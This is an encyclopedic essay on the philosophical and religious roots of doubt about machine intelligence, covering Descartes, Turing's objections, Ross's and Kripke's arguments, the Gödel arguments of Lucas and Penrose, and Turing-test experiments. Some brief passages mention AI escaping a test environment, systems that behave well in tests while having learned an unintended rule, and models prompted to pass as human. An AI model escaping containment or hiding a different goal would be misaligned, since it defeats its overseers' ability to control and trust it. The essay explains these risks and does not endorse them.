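# Philosophical and religious roots of skepticism about machine intelligence

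## Four kinds of doubt about machine intelligence

Skepticism about machine intelligence includes four views that people often hold together: that machines cannot think, that they will never match people at some task, that certain work should not be given to them, and that warnings about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) are exaggerated. Parts of this skepticism are much older than computers. René Descartes argued in the seventeenth century that no machine could use words as flexibly as a person does, and he took this flexibility as evidence that people have a faculty of reason that mechanism could not explain. Scientists, philosophers and clergy applied similar convictions to the first electronic computers in the 1940s, and critics now apply them to chatbots.

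Five traditions supply most of the doubts that start from a view of what a mind is. Dualists hold that the mind, or part of it, is not physical, so no arrangement of physical parts could amount to a mind. Theological critics start from the teaching that God gave human beings a soul or made them in his image. Phenomenologists, who study experience as people live it, hold that intelligence depends on having a body and a place in the world. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky hold that the core of grammar is inborn, and many of them doubt that a system can acquire a language from statistics alone. Humanist critics hold that people owe one another a kind of judgment and respect that they should not delegate to machines.

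Many other doubts have nothing to do with the nature of minds. An engineer may think that training data will run out, and an economist may think that the returns will never cover the cost of the chips. These doubts call for technical and financial evidence and are a separate subject.

### Performance, mind, moral and risk claims

Someone who says that a computer could never be a poet may mean that it will never write a good poem, that it would feel nothing while writing one, or that people should not give it the job. Different evidence bears on each of these claims.

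A *performance claim* is the claim that machines will never be able to do some task that people can do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed examples he had heard, such as that no machine would ever learn from experience, use words properly or have a sense of humor.

A *mind claim* is the claim that a machine does not understand, think or feel, whatever it does. *Can Machines Think*, an early reply to Turing, gives a clear example. If a machine repeated "I feel toothache", people would not give the words the weight they have when a human says them, and might suppose there was a gramophone record inside.

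A *moral claim* is the claim that people should not give a machine some role, even if the machine could fill it. Someone may hold, for instance, that no computer should sentence a criminal, no matter how fair its sentences would be.

A *risk claim* concerns whether advanced AI could escape human control or threaten humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses the danger, and *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument premise by premise. He argues that untestable claims are religious speculation, not science. He also finds the fear self-contradictory because it involves an AI able to destroy the world but so limited that a bug in its code could derail it.

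Only a performance claim can be refuted by an ordinary demonstration. It has the form "no machine will ever do X", so one machine that does X refutes it. Such claims tend to have little support. Turing thought that most of them came from habit, because people who have seen thousands of machines, each ugly and good for one narrow purpose, conclude that machines must be like that. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

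Someone who makes a mind claim already accepts that a machine could behave as if it had a mind. If the machine with the toothache goes on to describe the pain, name the tooth and ask for a dentist, the skeptic will regard this as a longer gramophone record. Inferring a mind from behavior requires a theory of what minds are, which is what the two sides dispute. Demonstrations don't refute a moral claim either, because anyone who makes one grants from the start that the machine has the ability.

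Claims about risk are hard to test. A system that breaks out of a test environment makes loss of control more plausible, and a long run of obedient systems makes it less plausible, but neither settles what a more capable system would do. A catastrophe would refute those who deny the danger, but nobody can use a catastrophe as a test. Andreessen therefore has a point about testability, though it applies to confident denial as much as to confident alarm.

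In practice, people shift from one kind of claim to another. Turing noticed that claims about what machines could never do were often "disguised forms of the argument from consciousness". When shown how a machine could do the thing, a critic dismisses the method as "really rather base" because it is mechanical. The critic thus replaces a claim about performance with one about minds just as the first is about to fail. It is reasonable to hold both claims, and some critics have held only the one about minds from the start. John Searle, in his Chinese room argument, allowed that a program might pass for a speaker of Chinese and denied only that it would understand the language. Views about machine minds also need not determine views about moral standing. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), both sides of the public debate over the moral standing of AI assume that it depends on whether the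 systems are sentient. The paper argues that a system permanently without experience could still have such standing.

### Turing's nine objections

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion, so he replaced it with the imitation game, now called the Turing test. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine to work out which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with storage for roughly a billion binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of picking correctly after five minutes. Scholars dispute how literally he meant this. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, reads the game as a thought experiment that Turing varied to meet particular critics, not as the design for a trial.

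Turing then answered nine objections, which are a useful early list of doubts about machine intelligence. The table uses his labels, but the grouping by kind and tradition is a later interpretation, and several objections could fit in more than one group.

| Objection | In one line | Kind of claim | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theological | Thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave only to human beings. | Mind | Theological, with a dualist view of the soul |
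| "Heads in the sand" | Thinking machines would be dreadful, so let us hope they are impossible. | Risk, in the form of a wish | Humanist, in its concern for human standing |
| Mathematical | Gödel's theorem limits every machine but not the human intellect. | Performance | Closest to dualist |
| Consciousness | A machine might write a sonnet but would not feel it or know that it had written it. | Mind | Dualist in ancestry, biological in its 1949 form |
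| Various disabilities | Machines will never be kind, fall in love, learn from experience, and so on. | Performance | None in particular |
| Lady Lovelace's | A machine does only what people know how to order it to do. | Performance | Engineering |
| Continuity in the nervous system | The brain varies smoothly, and a digital computer moves in steps. | Performance | Biology |
| Informality of behavior | No set of rules covers everything people do, so people are not machines. | Performance | Phenomenological |
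| Extrasensory perception | A telepath could outdo any computer at the game. | Performance | Closest to dualist |

The last entry looks odd now because the evidence for telepathy has not held up. Turing believed that the statistical evidence was overwhelming, and he saw that if telepathy were real, the idea that bodies simply obey the known laws of physics would be among the first to be abandoned.

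Gonçalves's *Can machines think?* traces most of the other objections to three scientists who argued with Turing in the late 1940s. Douglas Hartree, a physicist, revived Ada Lovelace's remark from the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine "has no pretensions" to originate anything. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, brought up Gödel at a seminar in Manchester in October 1949 and argued that one can fully specify a machine but not a mind. According to the minutes, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that nobody could work out the program of even quite a simple machine by studying it from outside.

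Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, made the argument from consciousness in a lecture in June 1949. His standard was a machine that could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". He cited Descartes's remark that a parrot repeats only what someone has taught it, a passage Turing marked in pencil in his copy of the lecture. Jefferson also warned that the idea of "thinking like machines" served harmful political dogmas and weakened religious beliefs on which social conduct rested.

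Turing's list has no objection from linguistics, unless one counts the claim that machines cannot use words properly. It also has no moral objections, although his contemporaries were making them. In June 1949, a Catholic priest wrote to *The Times* urging scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research, and an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* did the same later that month. Both referred to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's novel about a revolt of the machines.

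The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* distinguishes three views of what a machine would show by winning Turing's imitation game. For a behaviorist, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks, so a machine that wins thinks. On an inductive view, winning is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On a response-dependence view, a machine thinks if the people who play with it react to it as a thinking thing.

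After Turing, functionalism gave firmer support to the idea of thinking machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists hold that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is its role in the system it belongs to, not what it is made of. Suppose that in humans the firing of certain nerve fibers plays the role of pain, in that injury causes it and it makes the person want the pain to stop. On this view, if a silicon state in an android had the same causes and effects, the android would be in pain too. The encyclopedia's entry *The Turing Test* points out that whether a digital computer can have a mind then becomes at least partly an empirical question.

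Functionalism is more demanding than behaviorism. In the 1950s Claude Shannon and John McCarthy noted that a machine might play the imitation game by looking up its replies in a suitable dictionary. A behaviorist has to say that this machine thinks, but a functionalist can deny it because nothing inside the machine plays the role that beliefs and reasons play in a person. So even someone who is sure that machines can have minds may ask how a fluent machine produces its answers.

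### Written rules and trained networks

Until the 1980s most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which a program follows explicit rules over symbols. A programmer could use symbols for dogs and tails to enter the statement that dogs have tails, and the program would apply rules of inference to derive the consequences. This worked well for logic, algebra and some games. Everyday situations were much harder, in part because of what researchers called the frame problem. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, describes it as the difficulty of stating which effects of an action matter and which do not. When a robot moves a cup, its program must record that the cup has a new position and that the walls are still the same color, without a separate rule for every trivial thing that stays the same. Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic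 of the period, saw this difficulty as a limit on any rule-based system.

Nobody writes such rules for a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind current chatbots. Its developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that are initially random. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The program then adjusts each number slightly to make the actual next word or fragment more probable. After trillions of corrections, the network predicts text well and can reproduce a great deal of grammar, fact and argument.

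Developers then turn the predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and applying reinforcement learning, which strengthens the tendencies behind high-scoring attempts. The scores may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. In use, the model writes its reply one fragment at a time, sampling each from the probabilities it computes.

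Turing's proposal was closer to machine learning than to symbolic AI. He estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits a day, might finish the necessary program in fifty years, and he thought a quicker method was desirable. He suggested building a simple "child" machine and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected its teacher to know little about what was going on inside it.

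The change of method affects some of the older doubts but not others. An argument that nobody could ever write down the rules of common sense may be right about symbolic AI without applying to LLMs, because their developers do not try to write down those rules. An argument that no computation can understand anything applies to both.

By late 2026 the strongest LLMs also work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with software tools. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. They still state falsehoods with confidence. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) count LLMs among the first artifacts able to produce extended, novel and fitting language across a wide range of subjects, but they insist that whether this reflects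 understanding is a separate question.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports an experiment on GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B in which interrogators spoke to a person and a machine at the same time. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely. Only one participant mistook the machine for a human, so they call claims of a pass premature. They tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, so their result is weak evidence about the systems of 2026, but their stricter procedure is still worth keeping.

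### Where a doubt comes from and whether it is true

Someone can hold a belief about the mind and a forecast about machines without the first having shaped the second, since many religious people expect machines to outdo them and many atheists do not. A belief about the mind counts as shaping a forecast when the author derives the forecast from it or says that the forecast came from it.

Jefferson's doubt rested on his conviction that emotion and hormones color all animal thought. When the neurophysiologist Grey Walter was building mechanical tortoises, Jefferson predicted from this that a real tortoise would soon find one "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Hartree's doubt belongs with engineering, because his argument depended little on his strong convictions. He told a newspaper in 1946 that the fashion for decrying human reason led straight to Nazism. But his case against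 the phrase "electronic brain" rested on how operators instructed the machines of the day, and he called the possibility of a machine that learns "a stimulating and exciting question".

Showing that a doubt has philosophical or religious roots does not refute it, even if those roots are well documented. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. An argument that depends on people having immaterial souls fails if they have none, but its conclusion may still be true, and someone else may have a better argument for it. For example, a believer who thinks computers feel nothing because God gave them no souls could still be right that they feel nothing, if feeling requires living tissue.

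Turing attributed the popularity of the theological objection to a wish to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, but he still answered it in theological terms. He offered consolation instead of a reply only to the "heads in the sand" objection. This was reasonable, because hoping that something is impossible is no reason to think it is.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) analyzes the "root causes" of doubt about the dangers of AI and proposes interventions to reduce it, at least among AI researchers. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort the doubts by the type of mistaken thinking involved. Such a classification is useful once someone has shown that the doubts are mistaken, but it cannot show this itself. Arguments for machine intelligence could be treated the same way. If motives could discredit an argument, they would discredit Turing's as well as Jefferson's. Turing's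 friend and former student Robin Gandy recalled that the 1950 paper was meant partly "as propaganda", and Turing himself described two of its analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief".

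## The immaterial mind: Descartes's two tests and the argument from exact thought

Part V of Descartes's *Discourse on Method* (1637) contains the best-known early argument that no machine could pass for a person. Descartes regarded the bodies of animals as machines and thought nobody could tell a well-built mechanical monkey from a living one. But a mechanical human, he wrote, would fail two tests.

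Descartes's first test is of language. A machine might utter words that fit what someone does to it, such as asking what a person wants when touched in one place and crying out that it is being hurt when touched in another. But it could not vary its words to answer the meaning of whatever people say in its presence, as even the dullest human beings can. The second test is of action. A machine might do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

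Both predictions rest on the same reasoning. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He thought it "morally impossible" for a machine to hold enough arrangements to act as people do in all the circumstances of life. In his time, the phrase meant too improbable to take seriously, though not contradictory.

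Descartes used the argument to support dualism. If no arrangement of matter could produce general good sense, then the rational soul could not have come from matter, and God must have created it separately. Later dualists also reason in the opposite direction, expecting every purely physical device to lack flexible speech and action because they already believe these come from a nonphysical reason. Both arguments imply that no machine could speak and act flexibly, so a machine that did would refute that claim. It would not refute dualism, since people might have immaterial souls even if conversation does not require one, but it would remove Descartes's evidence.

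The weak step in Descartes's argument is the idea that each action needs its own arrangement. In 1936 Turing described a single machine that can carry out any computation that any other computing machine can, given the right instructions. An LLM uses the same fixed set of numbers to answer a question about plumbing and to translate a poem. People constantly type requests that nobody has written before, and no stock of prepared replies could cover them. This makes it hard to accept the reply a Cartesian might give, that training has given the network a separate arrangement for every occasion.

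### The language test and the Turing test

Experiments on the Turing test provide the most careful evidence about machine conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first reported theirs in a 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. For the fuller version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Games lasted at most five minutes, and an interrogator who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the human half the time.

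Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords and follows fixed rules, and GPT-4o with the minimal prompt. They then ran a longer study with 205 new participants and 396 games of exactly fifteen minutes, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

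| System | Instructions | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% | not tested |

With the persona prompt, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person. Temtsin and colleagues, whose participants needed more than five minutes, suspected that short time limits explained earlier passes. The fifteen-minute games partly address this concern, and interrogators who exchanged more messages in them were no more accurate. However, Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and nobody has yet published a test of current models that lasts for hours.

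The comparison most relevant to Descartes is between ELIZA and GPT-4o. ELIZA is close to the machine he imagined, which says a fitting phrase when touched in the right place. GPT-4o can give a relevant reply to almost anything. Yet interrogators took the two for human about equally often, so the game does not measure the ability Descartes had in mind. Several people who chose ELIZA thought it too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Not knowing something was one of the best signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures how humanlike a witness seems more than how intelligent it is.

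*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of the five-minute conversations to test automatic judges. The original interrogators had been right in 55 percent of these pairs, and in only 40 percent when the machine had a persona. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right in 89 percent. The machines' text therefore contained patterns that people did not notice. GPTZero was right only 59 percent of the time on ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognized every time.

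People are better at telling humans from machines when they can hear the other party. In the spoken conversations of *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges were correct about 73 percent of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants mistook group discussions written by language models for human ones 39 percent of the time.

A small experiment tested whether a machine could imitate a particular person to people who knew that person. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and had 20 friends and colleagues act as interrogators. The interrogators chose the system over friends imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the study mainly shows that the machine is no longer certain to lose.

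These studies don't settle how long a machine can deceive an alert judge. Descartes's language test is easier, since it requires only that a machine respond to the meaning of what people say to it. His prediction that no machine could do this has failed, because LLMs do it every day, and even their false answers usually address the question.

Descartes took varied and fitting speech as the one reliable outward sign of thought, so someone who keeps that rule should now grant that LLMs think. Freire and colleagues reject the rule for machines. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, for the impression that humanlike text must have a mind behind it. A dualist can accept their position only by giving up Descartes's 1637 argument. Rapaport (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist at Buffalo, thinks that what intelligence really is matters less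 than whether people take an LLM to be intelligent.

### The test of action

Descartes's forecast about action described machines well for more than three centuries. A calculator multiplies faster than any person but can only do arithmetic, and the chess programs of the 1990s could not play checkers. By contrast, a single AI agent in 2026 can write software, prove theorems, translate, and summarize case law, but it may lose track of a long conversation.

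The Turing-test experiments are a good example of this unevenness. GPT-4.5 usually failed when Jones and Bergen told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, but it could play a convincing student once someone described one. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take".

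A skeptic can always find a task that a given machine fails, but this proves little, because nobody can do most skilled tasks. The fair comparison is with an ordinary adult coping with whatever happens in the day. Agents still fall short of that standard, partly because they act mainly through software and partly because their mistakes are harder to predict than a person's. Descartes is still right that machines fail in places where people manage, but he was wrong about the reason. He expected them to fail wherever nobody had built in the particular skill, and current models do many things that nobody built in one by one.

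### Ross's argument from exact thought

Some modern dualists argue from the nature of thought and make no appeal to what machines fail to do. The most developed argument comes from Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. James Ross taught philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania and worked in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, restates the argument in three lines:

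1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. Therefore, no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking here means things like adding, squaring and drawing a valid inference. A process is determinate if it follows exactly one rule, and the facts about it exclude every other rule that would give a different answer in some possible case.

Ross defends the premise about thinking with the example of squaring. When someone squares 4 and gets 16, what she does would have worked for any number, including numbers too long for her to write down. If it would not have, she was not squaring, and may only have remembered that the answer is 16. The same holds for inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p". The inference is valid only because no inference of that form leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so a person who followed a rule that merely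 resembled it would not be reasoning validly.

The premise about physical processes rests on an example that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982. Kripke defined an operation called "quus". If x and y are both less than 57, then x quus y is x + y. Otherwise it is 5. So 7 quus 5 is 12, the same as 7 plus 5, but 68 quus 57 is 5, while 68 plus 57 is 125.

If a calculator has never received a number as large as 57, everything it has done fits "plus" and "quus" equally well. Someone can rule out quus by typing in 68 and 57 and seeing 125. But however long the record grows, some other rule will fit it equally well and differ from addition only for larger numbers. Ross gives one that differs from addition only after 10<sup>40</sup> years.

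According to Kripke, examining a calculator's circuits does not establish that it adds. If an engineer studies the circuits and predicts 125, but the display shows 5, she will say that a part has failed. Yet 5 is an error only if the device was supposed to add, which is the fact in question. The designer's intentions can settle this, but they are thoughts, not physical features of the calculator. Ross concludes that the calculator never adds, even when every answer is right: "The machine adds the way puppets walk." He applies the same reasoning to functionalism. If adding is a role that physical states play, those states must determine that role and rule out rival roles, and he holds that they cannot.

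Ross's argument concerns thought, not feelings. Feser points out that the Aristotelian tradition treats pain, the sight of red and a dog's desire for food as bodily, and only the grasp of concepts and reasoning with them as immaterial. Feser's dualism therefore differs from Descartes's picture of a soul joined to a separate machine. Feser (2017) describes a human being as one substance with both bodily and nonbodily activities, whose intellect normally needs the senses and the imagination.

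### Replies to Ross

The most important objection is that people are in the same position as the calculator. Kripke's puzzle was originally about people, who have also added only finitely many numbers. If someone says to herself "I mean plus, not quus", a skeptic can ask what she means by "plus". Philosophers such as W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett accept that nothing fixes the content of our thoughts exactly.

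Ross replies that the cost of this denial is "astronomical". If nobody really adds or reasons validly, then mathematics and logic are not what they seem, and the skeptic's own argument is not valid either. He also thinks the denial defeats itself, because someone who says that people never really add must have a definite idea of adding.

This reply works against anyone who says that thoughts have no definite content at all. It is weaker against the more modest view that people's thoughts are only definite enough to distinguish adding from its rivals in every case that comes up. Someone who holds this view can use the word "addition" with its ordinary definiteness while denying that anyone's thoughts are perfectly definite. Mathematics would lose little, since proofs require people to agree about each step, and computer programs, which on Ross's view never reason, already check such steps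 reliably.

Another objection accepts that thought is determinate but holds that physical processes are too. According to Feser, *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (Dillard, 2011) suggests that Kripke shows only that we cannot tell from our evidence which rule a device follows, and that a logic gate in a chip really is one kind of gate and not another. Feser answers that a circuit could be a broken gate of another kind, and that Kripke meant his point to hold even for an all-knowing observer.

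Critics can also argue that a complete physical description of the calculator, including every weak wire, would fix what it would display for any input, even one that nobody ever types. The calculator would then follow exactly one rule. That rule would not be addition, because the calculator would run out of memory on long enough numbers, so Ross could still claim that it does not strictly add. But a brain would run out of memory too. The argument then depends on whether a person's understanding of addition extends beyond anything her brain could do, and Ross has to assume that it does.

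Feser discusses two other replies. Robert Pasnau accused Aquinas of confusing features of a thought with features of what it is about, as if a thought about a red car had to be red. Feser responds that Ross attributes exactness to the thinking itself and not only to its object. Brian Leftow suggested that the brain and its surroundings together might determine what the brain alone does not. Feser answers that the two together are just a larger machine, with the same problem.

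Even if all these replies fail, it remains unclear how being immaterial would help a mind fix a rule. Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a special mental state unlike any other, and complained that this leaves the state mysterious. Ross gives a reason to think that something nonphysical fixes the rule, but he does not explain how. His argument is valid, so the dispute is over its premises. A materialist who thinks that human reasoning is only approximately exact can reject the argument without absurdity.

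### What dualists say about language models and risk

Ross's conclusion is a mind claim and sets no limit on what a machine can produce, whereas the Gödel argument implies that some truths are out of a machine's reach. Ross allowed that machines get the results people get, "perhaps even more reliably than we do", and compared them to flight simulators, in which pilots really train but do not fly. If an LLM proves a theorem, Ross can accept the proof as correct and still hold that only the mathematicians who follow it have done any reasoning. His position here resembles Searle's in the Chinese room argument.

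Feser applies the argument to computers in general. In Feser (2013), *Can machines beg the question?*, a reply to the critic Robert Oerter, he maintains that the physical properties of a system never settle whether it is adding or reasoning validly. He announced a later essay, "The Illusion of Artificial Intelligence", in Feser (2024), *The illusion of AI*. A reader commented there that materialists have a harder time giving a principled reason why ChatGPT does not think. Functionalists may still find such a reason, but they have to examine how the model produces its answers, whereas Feser's argument rules out thought in any computer beforehand.

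An essay in Public Discourse (2025), by a writer who teaches Aquinas's account of angels, likewise argues that a machine is not a mind just because it appears to do some of what intelligent creatures do. The writer concedes that philosophers need an adequate theory of intelligence to defend this view without seeming prejudiced. Such Catholic writers also draw on church teaching about the soul, but Ross meant his argument to stand without it.

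Other dualists are far more open to machine minds. David Chalmers argues that the physical facts alone do not guarantee that anyone feels anything, yet he holds that a machine organized like a brain would be conscious. In a 2010 paper on the "singularity", he took seriously the prospect of machines much more intelligent than people and discussed how to constrain their values.

Ross's argument doesn't count against such a prospect. If a machine only simulates planning, its plans can still succeed, just as a calculator's simulated sums can balance a company's accounts. His followers can therefore worry about AI as much or as little as anyone else. The quus example also resembles a problem that safety researchers face. A system that has behaved well in every test may have learned the rule its developers intended, or another rule that gives the same results until the situation changes.

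## Gödel's theorem as an argument against thinking machines

Ross's argument from exact thought allows that a machine might get every answer right, but three decades earlier the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas had claimed that for any machine there is a truth of arithmetic that people can recognize and the machine cannot. He relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026) describes the theorem as proof that mathematics can never have a "theory of everything".

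### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Both must be explicit enough that a computer could check any proof. A system is consistent if it cannot prove both a statement and its opposite. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers.

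To prove this, Gödel gave every statement and every proof a number, which turned claims about provability into claims about whole numbers. For any such system F, he constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when G has no proof in F. If G had a proof in F, then F could also prove that G is provable, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. That would contradict G, making F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, G has no proof in F and is therefore true.

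A mathematician can carry out this whole argument inside F, provided F contains the usual principles of arithmetic, so "if F is consistent, then G" is a theorem of F. F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because that proof and this theorem together would give a proof of G. This is Gödel's second theorem, and most objections to Lucas depend on it.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, set out to refute mechanism, the view that minds can be explained as machines. His argument has four steps:

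1. A machine has a limited number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true match the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine can never produce G as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something the machine cannot, and the person's mind is not that machine.

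Adding G to the machine's axioms only produces a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding its own Gödel sentences forever corresponds to a larger system that still has one. Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person can outdo only one machine at a time in this way. Lucas thought that was enough, because anyone who says the mind is a machine has to name the machine, and he could then point to something it cannot do.

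He admitted that the missing ability was a small one. He expected machines to outdo people in many respects, and he thought engineers could one day reproduce any one piece of mindlike behavior. He claimed only that no single machine could reproduce every piece.

### Does anyone know that G is true?

The weak point is the third step. Gödel's proof shows that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, a person must also know that F is consistent. People have good reasons to think that a familiar system such as ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but they may have none for a system that supposedly matches an entire human mind. If a person's reasoning did match F, and F were consistent, Gödel's second theorem would prevent her from proving F's consistency. So Lucas has to assume that people can do something a machine could not, which is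 what he set out to show.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared. Putnam also suggested that people may be inconsistent machines. Every statement is provable in an inconsistent system, so such a machine could prove any Gödel sentence.

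Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake and withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. This shows that people try to be consistent, but not that they succeed. Lucas himself mentioned early set theory, whose basic ideas seemed like common sense until logicians derived a contradiction from them.

Lucas also argued that Gödel ruled out only a formal proof of a system's consistency from inside that system, and that a mind can step outside it and argue informally. Mathematicians do this, as when Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic using principles that go beyond arithmetic. But a machine could have those principles too, and the question of consistency would then arise for the larger system. Finally, Lucas held that people must assume their own consistency to think at all. That may be so, but an assumption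 isn't knowledge, and an engineer could build a machine that relies on the same assumption without counting it as a theorem.

C. H. Whiteley turned Lucas's argument against him with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas could not assert it without contradicting himself, yet everyone else can see that it is true. If being unable to consistently assert such a truth showed that someone was a mere machine, Lucas would have been one.

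Paul Benacerraf raised a different problem in 1967. To write down a system's Gödel sentence, a person must understand its rules well, and the rules of a human mind may be too complicated for any human to understand. He concluded that Lucas had shown at most that either no formal system captures human arithmetical ability or people could not comprehend the one that does. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him write the sentence down. With enough help he might well succeed, but he would still need a reason to believe that the system was consistent.

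In 1951 Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that nobody could ever solve. Lucas believed, perhaps correctly, that Gödel rejected the second possibility, but the theorem itself leaves both open.

### Penrose's version

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), which stayed fairly close to Lucas. *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) reworked it and added a new argument, which Penrose (1996) restated in a reply to nine critics.

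Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle follow, and let F′ be F together with the statement "I am F". A mathematician who supposes this trusts her own methods, so she concludes that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, and that F′ is sound too. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, but F′ cannot prove it. She established that sentence by supposing that she is F, and F′ should be able to prove everything she can establish that way, so she cannot be F.

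This version requires mathematicians to know that their own methods are sound, but not which system they are. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, argued that this premise leads to a contradiction by itself, even for a mind that is not a computer. If so, the premise is at fault and nothing about machines follows from the argument. Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the mathematician asserts only one type of claim, that a given computation never stops. He described an imaginary system that always judges such claims correctly and can safely trust itself. The example shows that this sort of self-trust is possible, but not that human mathematicians have it.

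Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, pointed out that mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose answered that such errors are correctable, and that he was concerned with the ideal that mathematicians strive for. He wondered how people could get close to a noncomputable ideal if they were only computers. But computers often get close to such ideals. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop, yet ordinary software answers the question correctly for many programs.

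The Stanford logician Solomon Feferman reviewed Penrose's book in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) and found mistakes in its logic. Penrose accepted and corrected them but said they did not affect the main argument. Feferman did not share the view that the mind is a computer, so his criticism was not a defense of AI. He objected that Penrose was replacing "the mind is nothing but a computer" with "the mind is nothing but sub-atomic physics". Penrose denied this, because he expected a fundamental change in physics, not an answer from the particles already known.

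The part of the argument that holds up best is the modest conclusion that mathematicians do not find truths by following an algorithm they could know to be sound. Penrose noted that none of the nine critics disputed this. Mathematicians might still follow an algorithm that is slightly unsound, or one whose soundness nobody can establish, but Penrose thought both possibilities implausible. He argued that natural selection would not have favored an algorithm suited to advanced mathematics in early humans. He also argued that engineers could not build one, because their methods, including artificial neural networks, would be known, and a logician could use that knowledge to work out the formal system behind the finished robot.

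Language models are a counterexample to the claim about engineers. Their developers know the training method in detail, but that knowledge does not establish that the resulting network is sound. The network is unsound, since it sometimes produces false statements, yet it can do advanced mathematics.

### Free will and unknown physics

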